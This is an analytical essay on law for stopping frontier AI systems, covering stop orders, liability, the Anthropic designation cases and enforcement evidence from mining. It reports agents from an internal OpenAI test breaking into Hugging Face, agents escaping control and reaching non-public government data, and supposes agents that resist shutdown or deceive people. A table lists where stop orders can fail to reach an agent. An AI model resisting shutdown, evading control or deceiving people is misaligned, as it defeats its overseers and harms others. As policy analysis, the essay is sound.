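Perez argues that the law should treat failure as normal in complex, tightly coupled systems, where a fault in one part reaches the others before anyone can step in. Somebody will therefore have to stop AI systems that go wrong, and Perez wants the law to settle in advance who does it and how.

The theory starts from older machines. An escalator is the simplest to stop because anyone can see the danger and may press the button. Even so, when a man was caught in the steps of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it, and he later died. A chemical plant is harder to stop because an abrupt halt can release the gas held in by the process, so trained operators shut it down in a set order. On a railway, one stopped train endangers the train behind it, so drivers, signallers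 and controllers have to coordinate. AI agents combine all these difficulties, and a capable agent may also resist being stopped.

A successful stop can also cause harm later. In 2013 an engineer parked an oil train above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic with too few hand brakes. Firefighters responding to a fire in the locomotive shut it down, as railway instructions directed, which left nothing running to supply the air brakes. The train rolled into the town, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

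Perez therefore proposes two layers of law that would apply whether or not anyone had done wrong. The first would require companies to keep the ability to stop a system at every point where that is possible, and give officials emergency authority over the underlying infrastructure and access to the evidence they need. The second would prepare for stops that fail, with backup channels and ways to limit and repair the harm.

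Normal failure doesn't make care pointless, because a careful developer may still have far fewer incidents than a careless one.

### Why the threat may add little caution

An order triggered by danger also imposes losses on careful developers. In the earlier example, a stop cost $1 billion and the authority acted after 80 per cent of incidents. A careless developer with a 0.3 chance of an incident expects to lose $240 million, and a careful one with a 0.2 chance expects to lose $160 million. Two-thirds of the careless developer's expected loss would therefore remain even if it took care. Officials could reduce that share by considering fault when they decide how long a stop lasts, but investigating fault takes time, which they may not have in an emergency.

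Competition raises b, the gain from misconduct. Suppose a developer can gain a month's lead over rivals, worth $300 million, by skipping tests it promised to run. A 20-day stop would cost the developer about $200 million. If the chance of a stop is 24 per cent, the expected loss is $48 million, well below the gain, so the developer skips the tests. At that chance, a stop would have to last more than four months to deter the developer.

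People inside the industry seem to feel this pressure. Perez reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies called for an international capacity to control the pace of automated AI development. In September the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a proposal by Dario Amodei that included coordinated checkpoints. Companies would have less need to coordinate if they expected to slow down on their own.

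Finally, the threat of a stop order after a catastrophe adds no deterrence if the catastrophe would ruin the developer anyway. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 0.1 per cent risk of causing $5 trillion of damage. The public's expected loss is $5 billion, but the company's is only $500 million, because it can't lose more than it has. The company therefore has reason to spend only a tenth of what prevention would be worth to everyone, and a threat to withdraw its model afterwards doesn't raise that amount. A stop order after a near miss would still cost the company something, so this argument applies only to orders issued after the catastrophe.

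Personal danger doesn't guarantee caution either. Pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable approach to a runway, but Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation report that they do so only about 3 per cent of the time. Most of the other approaches presumably end in a safe landing, so pilots may learn that continuing is usually safe. A developer that has got away with several rushed releases could easily draw the same lesson.

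A better trigger for stop orders would largely answer the first of these reasons, and longer stops would help with the second. Neither would help much if the order doesn't reach the system.

### What an order may miss

An agent consists of a model and a conventional program that carries out the model's instructions. The two usually run on different companies' servers. Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt it:

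| Place | Who usually controls it | What a stop there may leave |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Company using the agent | Other routes to the same task |
| The program's server | That company or a cloud firm | A program that someone can restart elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | A running program with requests under way |
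| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, because export controls govern only their purchase |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects outside, and possibly damaged logs |

No stop order reverses the payments a system has already made or the messages it has already sent. Perez found no law in force that provides for stopping a system at several places at once, or that covers the servers, chips or power supply a deployment runs on. So if a cloud firm holds a copy of a model, an order addressed only to the developer may leave officials relying on the developer's contract with that firm to stop that copy.

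Withdrawing a product from customers also doesn't affect models used only inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an internal test, which a withdrawal wouldn't have ended. A developer under a withdrawal order could keep using its best model for its own research, so it would lose sales but not necessarily its technical lead, which may matter more to it.

Models with published weights are even harder to withdraw. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that people who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards, often with very little computing power. Compliance with an order to destroy a model is also hard to check. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo company, to delete any models built with face data collected from its users and to confirm the deletion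 in a sworn statement. Perez points out that weights can be copied quickly and that further training can make the copies hard to recognise.

National borders also limit an order's reach. Perez contrasts two cases about Google's search results. Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order to remove links worldwide, while the EU's Court of Justice declined to require worldwide removal in a privacy case. An order that applies in only one market costs the developer less. If that market brings in a fifth of the developer's revenue, S may be closer to $200 million than to $1 billion.

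These gaps weaken containment as well as deterrence. It is unclear how a stop order would contain a model that has already been downloaded or one that a developer uses secretly in-house. The containment case is therefore most convincing for models that a developer runs on its own servers, where an order would also hurt the developer most.

### Sanctions that might deter better

Weil starts from the problem that developers create risks that other people bear, which economists call a negative externality. The remedy is to make developers pay. Under negligence, the ordinary rule for accidents, a victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability removes that requirement. American law already applies it to abnormally dangerous activities. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

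Weil prefers strict liability partly because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. A developer can satisfy a negligence standard by following established practice. If it must pay for all the harm it causes, it also has a reason to look for better methods.

Strict liability, like a stop order triggered by danger, applies even to careful developers. But damages rise and fall with the harm, so a developer gains by taking any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The cost of a stop depends on the developer's sales, which may have little to do with the danger, so a stop could ruin a developer over a small risk or cost it little over a large one.

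Ordinary damages can't deal with a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer. Weil proposes adding punitive damages after a near miss, when a system has done limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far more. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and a hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

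The punitive award is 200 times the compensation, and Weil accepts that courts are reluctant to approve high multiples. They also usually require proof of malice or recklessness, so judges or legislators would have to change the law. The award also depends on an uncertain estimate of risk. If the jury had put the risk at 0.02 per cent, the award would have been a tenth as large. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar guesses, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed.

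Insurance would make developers bear the cost earlier. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities, and a developer couldn't deploy a model if it could neither afford a policy nor cover the risk itself. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) also favours placing more liability on developers as models become more autonomous, because the customers operating them can then do less to prevent harm.

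Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would have tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs) use negligence rather than strict liability, because negligence takes more account of the benefits that AI brings to people who don't pay for it. But Ramakrishnan would relax the burden of proof. If a model did something that closely resembled a crime, a victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless.

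Other sanctions act on different parts of the deterrence formula:

- **Fines:** These take money from the developer and leave its customers with a working product, so officials have less reason to hold back.
- **Audits:** Outside inspection raises p, the chance of detection. California's expert panel would let the state revoke an auditor's licence for lacking independence or expertise, according to CalMatters.
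- **Licensing:** Officials can make permission to operate depend on a company's testing and security, which it controls, as well as on how dangerous its models are.
- **Personal liability:** This reaches the manager who gains from an early launch and might otherwise leave the company to pay. Perez notes that American courts sentenced two people to 40 and 84 months in prison over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

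Florida filed a civil suit against OpenAI on 1 June 2026, and the state's Attorney General wants the court to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for harm to Floridians. The state is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

Ball would instead reward careful developers with protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. To qualify, a company would need a government-authorised private body to certify that it meets a heightened standard of care. Certification could cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. But the protection would motivate developers only if they faced a credible threat of liability without it.

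### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safety practices. It also alleges that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares.

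California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents during tests more than 80 times but had told the public about only 27 of these cases, Xinhua reports. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that in one case OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026). It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to stronger safeguards.

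Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices, return money and give up any profits those practices produced. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Such an order would apply inside the company, where withdrawing a product has little effect. It would target the conduct that the state says made the break-in foreseeable, and customers would keep their service.

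The civil penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and its deterrent effect depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be at most $400,000, which is negligible for OpenAI. If the court found one violation for each of a million misled users, each defendant could owe $2.5 billion. A developer would have had little basis for estimating its expected sanction beforehand.

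Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued about seven weeks later. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes. A judge can issue a preliminary order before trial, but only if the state persuades the judge that it is justified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

It is too early to tell whether the suit will change OpenAI's behaviour. On 26 August, before Bonta announced the investigation, the company said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. It may have expected legal trouble, but it also had obvious reasons to fix a system that had just failed in public.

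Court orders also need policing. Perez cites Apple, which a court had ordered to let apps link to outside payment methods. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases, and in 2025 the court held it in contempt.

### Where liability falls short

Liability is slow even when it succeeds. Fathom, an organisation where Ball is a fellow, objects that non-expert judges and juries decide what counted as reasonable care only after someone has been hurt. It gives the example of a juror deciding which tests a company should have run ten years earlier, when the field was new. Weil answers that developers respond to the liability they expect, so legislators could shape their behaviour now by writing clear rules before any case reaches court. Such rules would help with deterrence, but they wouldn't stop a system that is already causing harm.

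The developer's assets also limit what victims can collect. This is a serious problem because most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate, as Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Punitive damages would help only if near misses usually precede catastrophes. Weil concedes that a developer confident of avoiding near misses could rationally run too large a risk of catastrophe. The cheapest ways to prevent small accidents might also do little to prevent enormous ones.

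Courts also deal poorly with harm spread thinly across many people. Perez observes that they depend on a claimant coming forward, and few people will sue over a small loss. Weil also accepts that tort law can't handle political disinformation, or harm only indirectly linked to a developer's decision. In Weil's hypothetical example, Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese laboratories learn from them, and OpenAI rushes out a dangerous release to stay ahead. Meta's decision contributes to the harm, but no court would plausibly hold the company liable.

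Ramakrishnan also worries that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. The article therefore calls for regulators or neutral experts who can check a developer's work before anything goes wrong. Weil's article replied to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which, by Weil's account, proposes using tort law mainly to fill gaps until such regulation exists.

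Several of these alternatives depend on a power to stop developers. To enforce Weil's insurance rule, someone must be able to halt a company that deploys a model without cover. A licence has little force if officials can't act against a company that operates without one. In both cases the stop would result from the developer's own choice, and the developer could avoid it by buying the insurance or getting the licence. The threat of such a stop can deter misconduct, even if the threat of a stop triggered by danger alone mostly does not.

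## The case that a discretionary power is itself a danger

Some critics worry more about how officials might use a power to suspend or withdraw AI systems than about what developers might do. They accept that such a power would frighten companies, but they expect the fear to make companies obedient without necessarily making them more careful.

The June order drew criticism from people who disagree about much else. The Star's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, objected that officials should not make such decisions "impulsively" or out of political favouritism. The entrepreneur Martin Varsavsky complained that any startup building frontier models was now at the government's mercy. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a technology think tank, thought a functioning administration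 would have asked for more tests or safeguards instead. Officials say they did ask, for hours, so whether Murphy's criticism holds depends on whose account is right.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the White House's new arrangement a "licensing system in disguise". Officials had examined models, held them back and let them return, but nobody outside knew what had made them too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Cato also dislikes formal licensing and thinks regulators can abuse it for political ends. It still prefers licensing to the current arrangement because a licensing agency has to give technical reasons in public and hear appeals.

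Free speech is a second concern. In another Cato piece, *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) warns that a power to punish AI companies without clear rules endangers expression that the constitution protects. Officials may not need to use the power, because they can hint at it until a company changes what it or its model says. This practice is known as jawboning, and a hint gives the company little to challenge in court.

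A discretionary power can be dangerous even if the officials who hold it have good intentions. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes recent American restrictions as improvised and often half reversed, but argues that part of each usually stays in place and that control keeps moving towards the state.

### What an unwritten rule deters

A developer that doesn't know what would trigger an order may avoid doing things that are legal. Suppose a new product would earn it $30 million, but it estimates a 5 per cent chance that the product will provoke an order costing $1 billion. The expected loss of $50 million is greater than the gain, so it never releases the product. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 was a milder case. According to Perez, OpenAI complied under protest with a government request. The delay may have been sensible, but outsiders can't tell without published criteria.

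When the grounds for an order are unwritten, a developer can also gain more from pleasing officials than from improving safety. Suppose an order would cost a developer $1 billion, and it puts the chance of one at 20 per cent. A $100 million safety programme would cut that chance to 15 per cent, reducing its expected loss by $50 million. Agreeing to whatever officials want would cost $10 million and cut the chance to 5 per cent, reducing the expected loss by $150 million. A developer interested only in money would make the concessions and skip the safety programme.

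Those concessions may include keeping quiet about the government or accepting its contract terms. Grossi (2026) argues in *Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight* that the administration has used contracts, licences and funding this way against law firms, universities and an AI company. Judges tend to defer to such measures because they look like routine management.

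### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces the dispute with the AI company, Anthropic, to autumn 2025, when the Pentagon told it to allow "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare, and thought lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

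On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either name it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with the company. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no authority to impose such a broad ban. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March.

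The analysis behind it was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and complained about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after the date on the memo, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

The designation is relevant because officials used a power meant for saboteurs against a company that had refused them. It was not a stop order, since the public could still use Claude. But Anthropic estimated that the measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns.

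### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, which Anthropic challenged in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly every claim on 27 August:

- **Free speech:** Officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. Lin relied on the timing and on the officials' own words.
- **Due process:** Anthropic had no notice of the case against it and no chance to answer before the penalty, and the government had shown no urgency that would excuse this.
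- **The statute:** Section 3252 of the defence procurement code covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system, and Anthropic did not fit that definition.
- **The reasoning:** The decision was arbitrary, and the record did not show that officials had considered any less intrusive measure.

Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The due process ruling also shows that a hearing could have corrected the misunderstanding behind Michael's main fear. Undisputed evidence established that Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, which the company could have explained in one meeting.

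The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit heard the challenge under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), and ruled against Anthropic by two to one on 25 September. The act covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulation whatever the motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority rejected Anthropic's challenge to the finding that no milder option was reasonably available.

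The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy, and that prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, not about an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

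Both courts could be right about the statutes, which are worded differently, but they disagree about why officials acted. Michael's memo supports Lin, because he listed Anthropic's public statements among the reasons the risk had grown. But he also listed its contract terms, and Anthropic had argued for AI safety for years before officials penalised it.

Supporters of the Pentagon think Lin gave too little weight to military needs. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the Pentagon needs certainty from a supplier its missions depend on. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but it doesn't explain why a defence contractor should have to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

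Both rulings stand for now. Lin's permanent injunction blocks the wider measures, while the FASCSA designation still keeps Claude out of defence contracts (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are a small sample, however,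 and the court does not appear to have decided by early December.

If the September ruling survives, it will deter the wrong conduct, because a developer can lose defence business over a safeguard it built into its model. A company that wants such business is safest building fewer safeguards or removing them on request. It is unclear how many companies have reacted this way. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned of a chilling effect on professional debate. But all of them were supporting Anthropic in court, and Anthropic itself has kept criticising the government.

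### Testing the safeguards

Most of these critics want limits on the power, and many want Congress to write them. The Atlantic Council has made the most detailed proposal. Some of its safeguards resemble rules that officials were already supposed to follow when they designated Anthropic, so that case provides some evidence of how such safeguards work.

Limiting this discretion starts with public criteria for which capabilities trigger a review, how serious a flaw must be to count as an emergency, how much notice a developer gets and how it can appeal. Publishing a rule isn't enough if the rule is vague. FASCSA's definition was public, but a developer could hardly have guessed from "otherwise manipulate" that training a model to refuse certain tasks would count.

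Before suspending public access to a model, officials would also have to produce a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm". They should have to attach their evidence to it. When Hegseth made his designation, section 3252 required him to state in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. He did, but there is no record that he considered any. The Atlantic Council's threshold may also be too high. It would have blocked the June order, because nobody has reported broad harm from Fable 5, but it would also block an order against a model that was about to help someone build a biological weapon. Adding "or imminent" after "ongoing" would allow an order in that case.

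Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours. Hegseth also had to notify Congress, and his letters did not describe any alternatives he had considered. Notifying Congress takes officials almost no effort and gives their opponents information they can use, but it does little to restrain officials when the president's party controls Congress.

An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. This would not have helped Anthropic in June, because Fable 5 returned after 19 days, but it would have mattered for the designation, which has no end date. For a developer losing $50 million a day, it would limit the loss from a mistaken order to $1.5 billion. But requiring new evidence could let a developer leave the flaw unfixed and wait out the month, because officials might have nothing new to report. Proof that the original danger remains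 should be enough for renewal.

California's panel would add a duty to use the least restrictive measure that works. The two procurement laws already contain a similar duty, which Lin enforced, but the D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's word. The duty is also hard to meet because officials need to know what a developer can technically restrict before they can choose the mildest measure. The June order, for example, limited foreign users but led to a shutdown for everyone.

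Prompt review by a court would be the most valuable safeguard and the hardest to provide. Anthropic sued on 9 March and Lin temporarily blocked the measures 17 days later, which is fast for a federal court. The D.C. Circuit refused a similar request in April and, even on an expedited schedule, took 200 days to reach a decision, according to dates in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A suspension as short as June's could be over before either court ruled. A law on stop orders would have to require judges to rule within days.

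Finally, the Atlantic Council proposes separating the people who judge a model from those who stop it. BIS, the export-control agency, could act only on a written finding from CAISI, which already tests frontier models. If CAISI's researchers found Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong, as Anthropic says, this rule might have prevented the June order. It would also have kept Michael from writing the risk assessment of a company he was bargaining with. But the separation would be incomplete, because CAISI and BIS both answer to the commerce secretary. CAISI also lacks money and a confirmed director.

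All of these safeguards fail if officials can use a different law. The Pentagon invoked two statutes against Anthropic and, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observe, needed to win under only one of them. Congress could make the new power exclusive. Grossi suggests that judges let officials burden speech only where Congress has clearly authorised that use of a power.

### When an agency reissues a halt

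An agency can also impose a new halt after a court strikes down the first. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and causing a huge oil spill. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar responded with a six-month moratorium on drilling new wells in water deeper than 500 feet, which stopped work on 33 wells that had nothing to do with the accident. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied vessels to the industry, and other companies sued.

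On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*. He accepted that the disaster was grave, but found that Salazar had not explained why the failure of one rig made all the others dangerous, or why Salazar had drawn the line at 500 feet. The department's report had also wrongly implied that outside engineers endorsed the moratorium.

Salazar announced the same day that he would issue a new order, so companies had little reason to restart drilling. The second moratorium came on 12 July with a much longer explanation. It defined the affected rigs by their equipment instead of by water depth, but stopped largely the same ones. Salazar lifted it in October. Feldman held the department in contempt for defying the injunction, but an appeals court reversed the contempt finding in 2012 because the injunction had forbidden only the first moratorium.

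The companies' court victory forced Salazar to give better reasons but did not get their rigs working. An AI developer could likewise win in court and still not get its model back in service. The Atlantic Council's demand for new evidence would be more useful as a condition for replacing an order that a court has struck down than as a condition for renewing an order.

The case is also a warning against stopping a whole industry because of one company's failure. Careful operators faced the same moratorium as careless ones, so they gained nothing by being careful.

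### Fairness and speed

Officials can act at once even if the law requires notice to Congress, an expiry date and later court review. A detailed finding, a separate evaluation and a hearing beforehand take time, which matters if AI agents are attacking another company's servers. Lin accepted that, under constitutional law, genuine urgency can justify acting first and hearing the other side afterwards, as when the government freezes a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it.

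Congress could build the same distinction into a stop power. Officials might be able to halt a model for three days on limited evidence, but need a full finding from a separate evaluator to go further. If a halt costs the developer $50 million a day, a mistaken one would cost it $150 million before officials needed that finding.

Slower procedures may let some guilty developers escape, which lowers q. They can still improve deterrence if they reduce the chance of a stop more for careful developers than for guilty ones. With a 0.6 chance of a stop for a developer caught misbehaving and 0.5 for a careful one, good behaviour was worth $30 million. If safeguards reduce these chances to 0.5 and 0.05, good behaviour is worth 0.3 × 0.45 × $1 billion, or $135 million, although officials stop fewer developers of both kinds. If heavier safeguards reduce the chance for a developer caught misbehaving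 to 0.15 and leave the other at 0.05, the value is $30 million again, the same as without safeguards.

Defenders of discretion can reply that uncertainty makes companies more cautious, which is true when companies are unsure how much safety is enough. A developer that doesn't know how many tests officials expect, for example, may run extra ones. But uncertainty about whether officials care about safety or something else doesn't have this effect, because extra tests may then make no difference.

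## What suspensions and closures have done in other industries

Researchers have measured the effects of fines, inspections and publicity on companies far more often than the effects of suspension and closure orders. The best studies of such orders come from American mining, where an inspector can order everyone out of a dangerous area. The evidence on aircraft and driverless cars comes from individual cases.

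### Certainty and severity

Nagin's conclusion that certainty deters better than severity rests on studies of individuals facing police and prison. An earlier review by Nagin found that putting more police on the street consistently reduces crime. Severity has some effect too. California's "three strikes" law threatens people who have two serious convictions with at least 25 years in prison for a third. They had about 20 per cent fewer arrests than similar people with only one such conviction, a modest reduction for so heavy a penalty. Nagin infers that lengthening a short sentence deters more than lengthening a long one.

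A change in American mining policy allowed a similar comparison for companies. In April 2007 the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) raised its fines, and that October it announced that it would carry out all legally required inspections, which it had previously failed to do. Gmeiner and Gmeiner (2022), in *Regulation Enforcement*, found that the higher fines alone had no effect. Once inspections increased, accidents fell by roughly 40 per cent at the surface mines affected and 20 per cent at the underground ones. Accidents fell only at mines whose local office had increased inspections by more than the median, so a nationwide cause is unlikely.

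The higher fines were already in force when inspections rose, so nobody knows whether the extra inspections would have worked as well without them. Inspectors can also order miners away from a hazard that the company has failed to fix. More inspections therefore raised the chance of a halt as well as a fine, and the effects of the two are hard to separate.

Large fines can make the companies that receive them safer. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) examines coal mines that the US Mine Safety and Health Administration cited for a "flagrant" violation, which carries a penalty of up to $220,000. Injuries at these mines then fell by 20 per cent. Productivity also fell, by 6 per cent, and the lost output was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries.

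*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) followed 217 large American paper mills from 1988 to 1996. It found that a fine for water pollution cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year, while an extra inspection reduced violations much less.

The two industries probably differ because violations at mills often went unpunished, while violations at mines often went undetected. Mills had to report their own discharges every month, so regulators knew about most violations (high p) but punished few of them (low q). In mining, many violations stayed hidden until an inspector arrived (low p), but a citation then normally led to a fine (high q). In each industry, enforcement worked best when it raised whichever of p and q was low.

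Frontier developers may face low values of both p and q. If each is 0.1, a stop costing $1 billion has an expected cost of only $10 million. Raising one to 0.5 brings the expected cost to $50 million, and raising both brings it to $250 million. Only the last would deter the $200 million breach used in earlier examples.

Weak enforcement might be worse than none. Earnhart and Friesen (2014), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, studied water pollution from 508 American chemical plants between 1995 and 2001. Raising either the frequency or the size of penalties reduced pollution where enforcement was strong, with frequency having the larger effect, but increased pollution where enforcement was weak. Earnhart and Friesen suggest that threats of punishment weaken managers' own wish to comply, and that a small threat doesn't create enough fear to make up for this.

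Earnhart and Friesen did not measure managers' motives, and the average plant discharged only about a third of what its permit allowed, so some of the extra pollution was legal. Still, the result is a warning for AI, because much of what developers now do for safety is voluntary. A government that threatens to withdraw models but rarely checks on developers could lose some of that voluntary work while deterring little misconduct.

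### What other companies learn

Most of the improvement that Shimshack and Ward measured came from mills that regulators had not fined. These mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, apparently because the fine showed them that the regulator was willing to act. This is the best evidence that punishing one company can change how others behave. It also concerns misconduct, because mills rarely exceeded their monthly discharge limits by accident.

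Shimshack and Ward found no effect from sanctions that cost no money. This is weak evidence against stop orders, because most of those sanctions were formal notices and administrative orders that left the mill running. A stop order costs the company revenue, so it is more like a fine.

Publicity can have a similar effect. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most American workplaces, issues a press release when a penalty exceeds a cutoff of $40,000 to $45,000. Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) used this cutoff to isolate the effect of publicity, because workplaces just above and just below it are much alike. One press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have. The American Economic Association's summary of the research, *Regulation by shaming* (2020), reports that violations fell by 73 per cent within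 about three miles of the workplace named in the release. Workplaces improved only where unions were strong, probably because bad publicity gave workers something to bargain with.

News of a stop order would reach every frontier developer within hours. Developers' staff might also have the effect that unions had in Johnson's study, since they are hard to replace and many have already called publicly for slower development. But the neighbouring workplaces in that study could tell what kind of rule the offender had broken. Rival developers could learn much less from the June order against Anthropic, because officials gave several different reasons for it.

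The most rigorous research covers inspections, not suspensions or closures. The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors tend to visit workplaces after a bad year, when injuries usually fall anyway. California avoided this problem by choosing some workplaces at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar ones. Inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, and the researchers found no loss of jobs or sales.

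The same team later studied a federal lottery for inspections covering 13,251 of the most dangerous workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that inspections reduced serious injuries by only about 4 per cent, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. About a quarter of the workplaces not selected were inspected within the next three years anyway, which may have hidden part of the effect.

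Neither trial measured deterrence in the strict sense. Levine notes that the California method could not measure how the possibility of inspection affected firms that were never inspected. An inspector may also improve safety just by pointing out a hazard the owner had missed.

Fewer ordinary injuries also might not mean fewer disasters. Workplace injuries are common enough to count every year, and inspectors mostly know what causes them. The worst harms from AI would be rare, and evaluators might not know what to look for. If a serious AI incident happened once every five years, it would take decades to notice that a new power had halved the rate.

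### Orders to close mines

American mine inspectors issue withdrawal orders often enough for researchers to study them statistically. These orders require a company to remove people from part of a mine, or stop using a machine, until it fixes the hazard. In *Interpreting MSHA Citations Through the Lens of Occupational Health and Safety Management*, Yorio, Willmer and Haight (2014) compared the orders that more than 13,000 mines received with injuries at those mines the following year, adjusting for the number of workers, hours worked and previous injuries.

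One additional order was associated with 0.8 per cent fewer injuries in 2003–2005 and 0.2 per cent fewer in 2006–2010. Citations for failing to investigate accidents were associated with much larger reductions, of about 18 and 10 per cent respectively. Yorio and colleagues suggest that companies learn from these citations how to prevent accidents, whereas an order often concerns a single hazard.

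This is direct evidence that being stopped changes a company's later conduct very little, but it has two weaknesses. Inspectors give more orders to badly run mines, which could hide any improvement the orders cause. Every mine in the comparison also faced the same threat of being stopped, so the comparison can't show how mines would behave without that threat.

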